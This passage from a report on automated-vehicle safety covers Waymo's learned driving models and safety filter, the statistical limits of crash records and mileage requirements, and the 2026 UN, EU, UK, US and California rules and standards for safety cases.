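Waymo lists reinforcement learning as one of several techniques in its system. It explains that closed-loop simulation makes the technique usable, because a policy can learn from the consequences of its actions only if the traffic responds to them. The models that drive the car take in camera, lidar and radar data and a detailed map, and propose a trajectory. This task is much broader than RRL-SG's, which is to choose one of five actions based on 15 numbers.

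A separate onboard validation layer, a safety filter in this report's terms, then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Unlike the RSS rules, this layer is "AI-based", and Waymo says it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning. The hard limits may be simple enough to verify, but a learned judgement that a path "risks a collision" comes with no proof that it is correct. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't specify whether it has its own perception, which determines how well it would catch a mistake like the misread speed in the braking example.

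Another model, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving after it happens, in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so that the driving model isn't evaluating itself. Human engineers handle the most complex cases.

The crash record reflects all of this together, along with the company's decisions on where to operate and when to suspend service, so it can't show how much each part contributes to safety. Suppose one driving model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and its filter catches 99.9% of them, while another proposes one every million miles and its filter catches 90%. Both cars then follow a dangerous path once in 10 million miles, and their crash records would look the same. But a sensor fault that disabled the filter would make the first car a thousand times more dangerous and the second only ten times. Engineers could tell the two apart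 by logging how often the filter intervenes, but crash statistics don't include that information.

Waymo's results show that a system that uses some reinforcement learning can be safer than average human drivers on city streets, but they provide very little support for using a policy like RRL-SG without the rest of such a system.

### What the new UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides through its own procedures how much of the Global Technical Regulation to adopt.

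Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an earlier expected date, about a month after the article's publication.

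The rules require the manufacturer to run an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The vehicle must record safety data on board, and the manufacturer must monitor and report what happens after launch. The central element is the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. In a session report included in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the texts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

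Automated vehicles must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026). That standard is higher than the average driver in the crash statistics, so a fleet could beat every benchmark in Waymo's tables without showing that it meets this standard. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft global regulation. One provision reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This resembles the aim of RSS, but lacks the formulas that define what causing a collision means.

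Governments have already begun work on the gaps. In working papers from autumn 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them. Japan wants the rules to address "end-to-end" systems, in which one network does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a system crashed. The Netherlands proposes to regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes for data, training and changes, so that authorities would not have to renew approval for every model update. This would be practical, but it would rely heavily on those processes, because statistical evidence about the old model does not cover the updated one.

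### National rules

The European Union already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which was last consolidated in March 2026. An authority must approve the automated driving system before the vehicle goes on sale.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles in use. As of July 2026, the government still had to write the detailed legislation under the Act, and Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements.

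China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (UNECE, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026).

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, but NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it would begin writing one. Federal law requires such standards to be stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. A safety case fits this requirement badly because two competent assessors can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. A physical test with a stated speed and distance fits well but covers only the situation tested. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027. In June 2026 the agency withdrew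 AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Congress has considered making the manufacturer's safety case a national requirement, but the Eno Center for Transportation, in its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, judged a passenger-vehicle bill unlikely to pass in the current session. NHTSA has funded a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards. The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules.

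California is stricter. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require a manufacturer of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for commercial service. Truck manufacturers must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), no other state will require a set number of miles.

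By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash excludes only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human benchmark. Meeting the requirement therefore cannot show that a system is safe, although the testing can expose one that is plainly not ready. California also requires the manufacturer to describe its safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV accepts that no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems. It asks manufacturers to state which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the case, but does not require them to submit all of that evidence.

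### Where a proof fits in

Three industry standards guide what goes into a safety case. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the system's design or perception was not good enough for the situation. Its term for such a weakness is "functional insufficiency", the phrase NHTSA used about emergency scenes. Under the standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations, and testing is weakest for the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this kind of reasoning to components that use AI, including the choice of training data. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

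Neither these standards nor the UN and California rules require a formal proof that the car will not crash, but a manufacturer may use one as evidence. For example, the RSS proof supports the claim that the ego vehicle will not run into the car ahead on a dry motorway, provided that the filter overrides the policy in time. The manufacturer must then justify each assumption separately in the safety case, with brake tests for the 6 m/s², sensor trials for the error in the leader's speed, traffic data for the 8 m/s² limit on the leader's braking, and some means of recognising that the road is dry. Most of that evidence is statistical, and the rule of three applies to it as well. To show with 95% confidence that the car mistakes a wet road for a dry one less than once in 10,000 times, an engineer needs 30,000 independent wet-road trials without a mistake.
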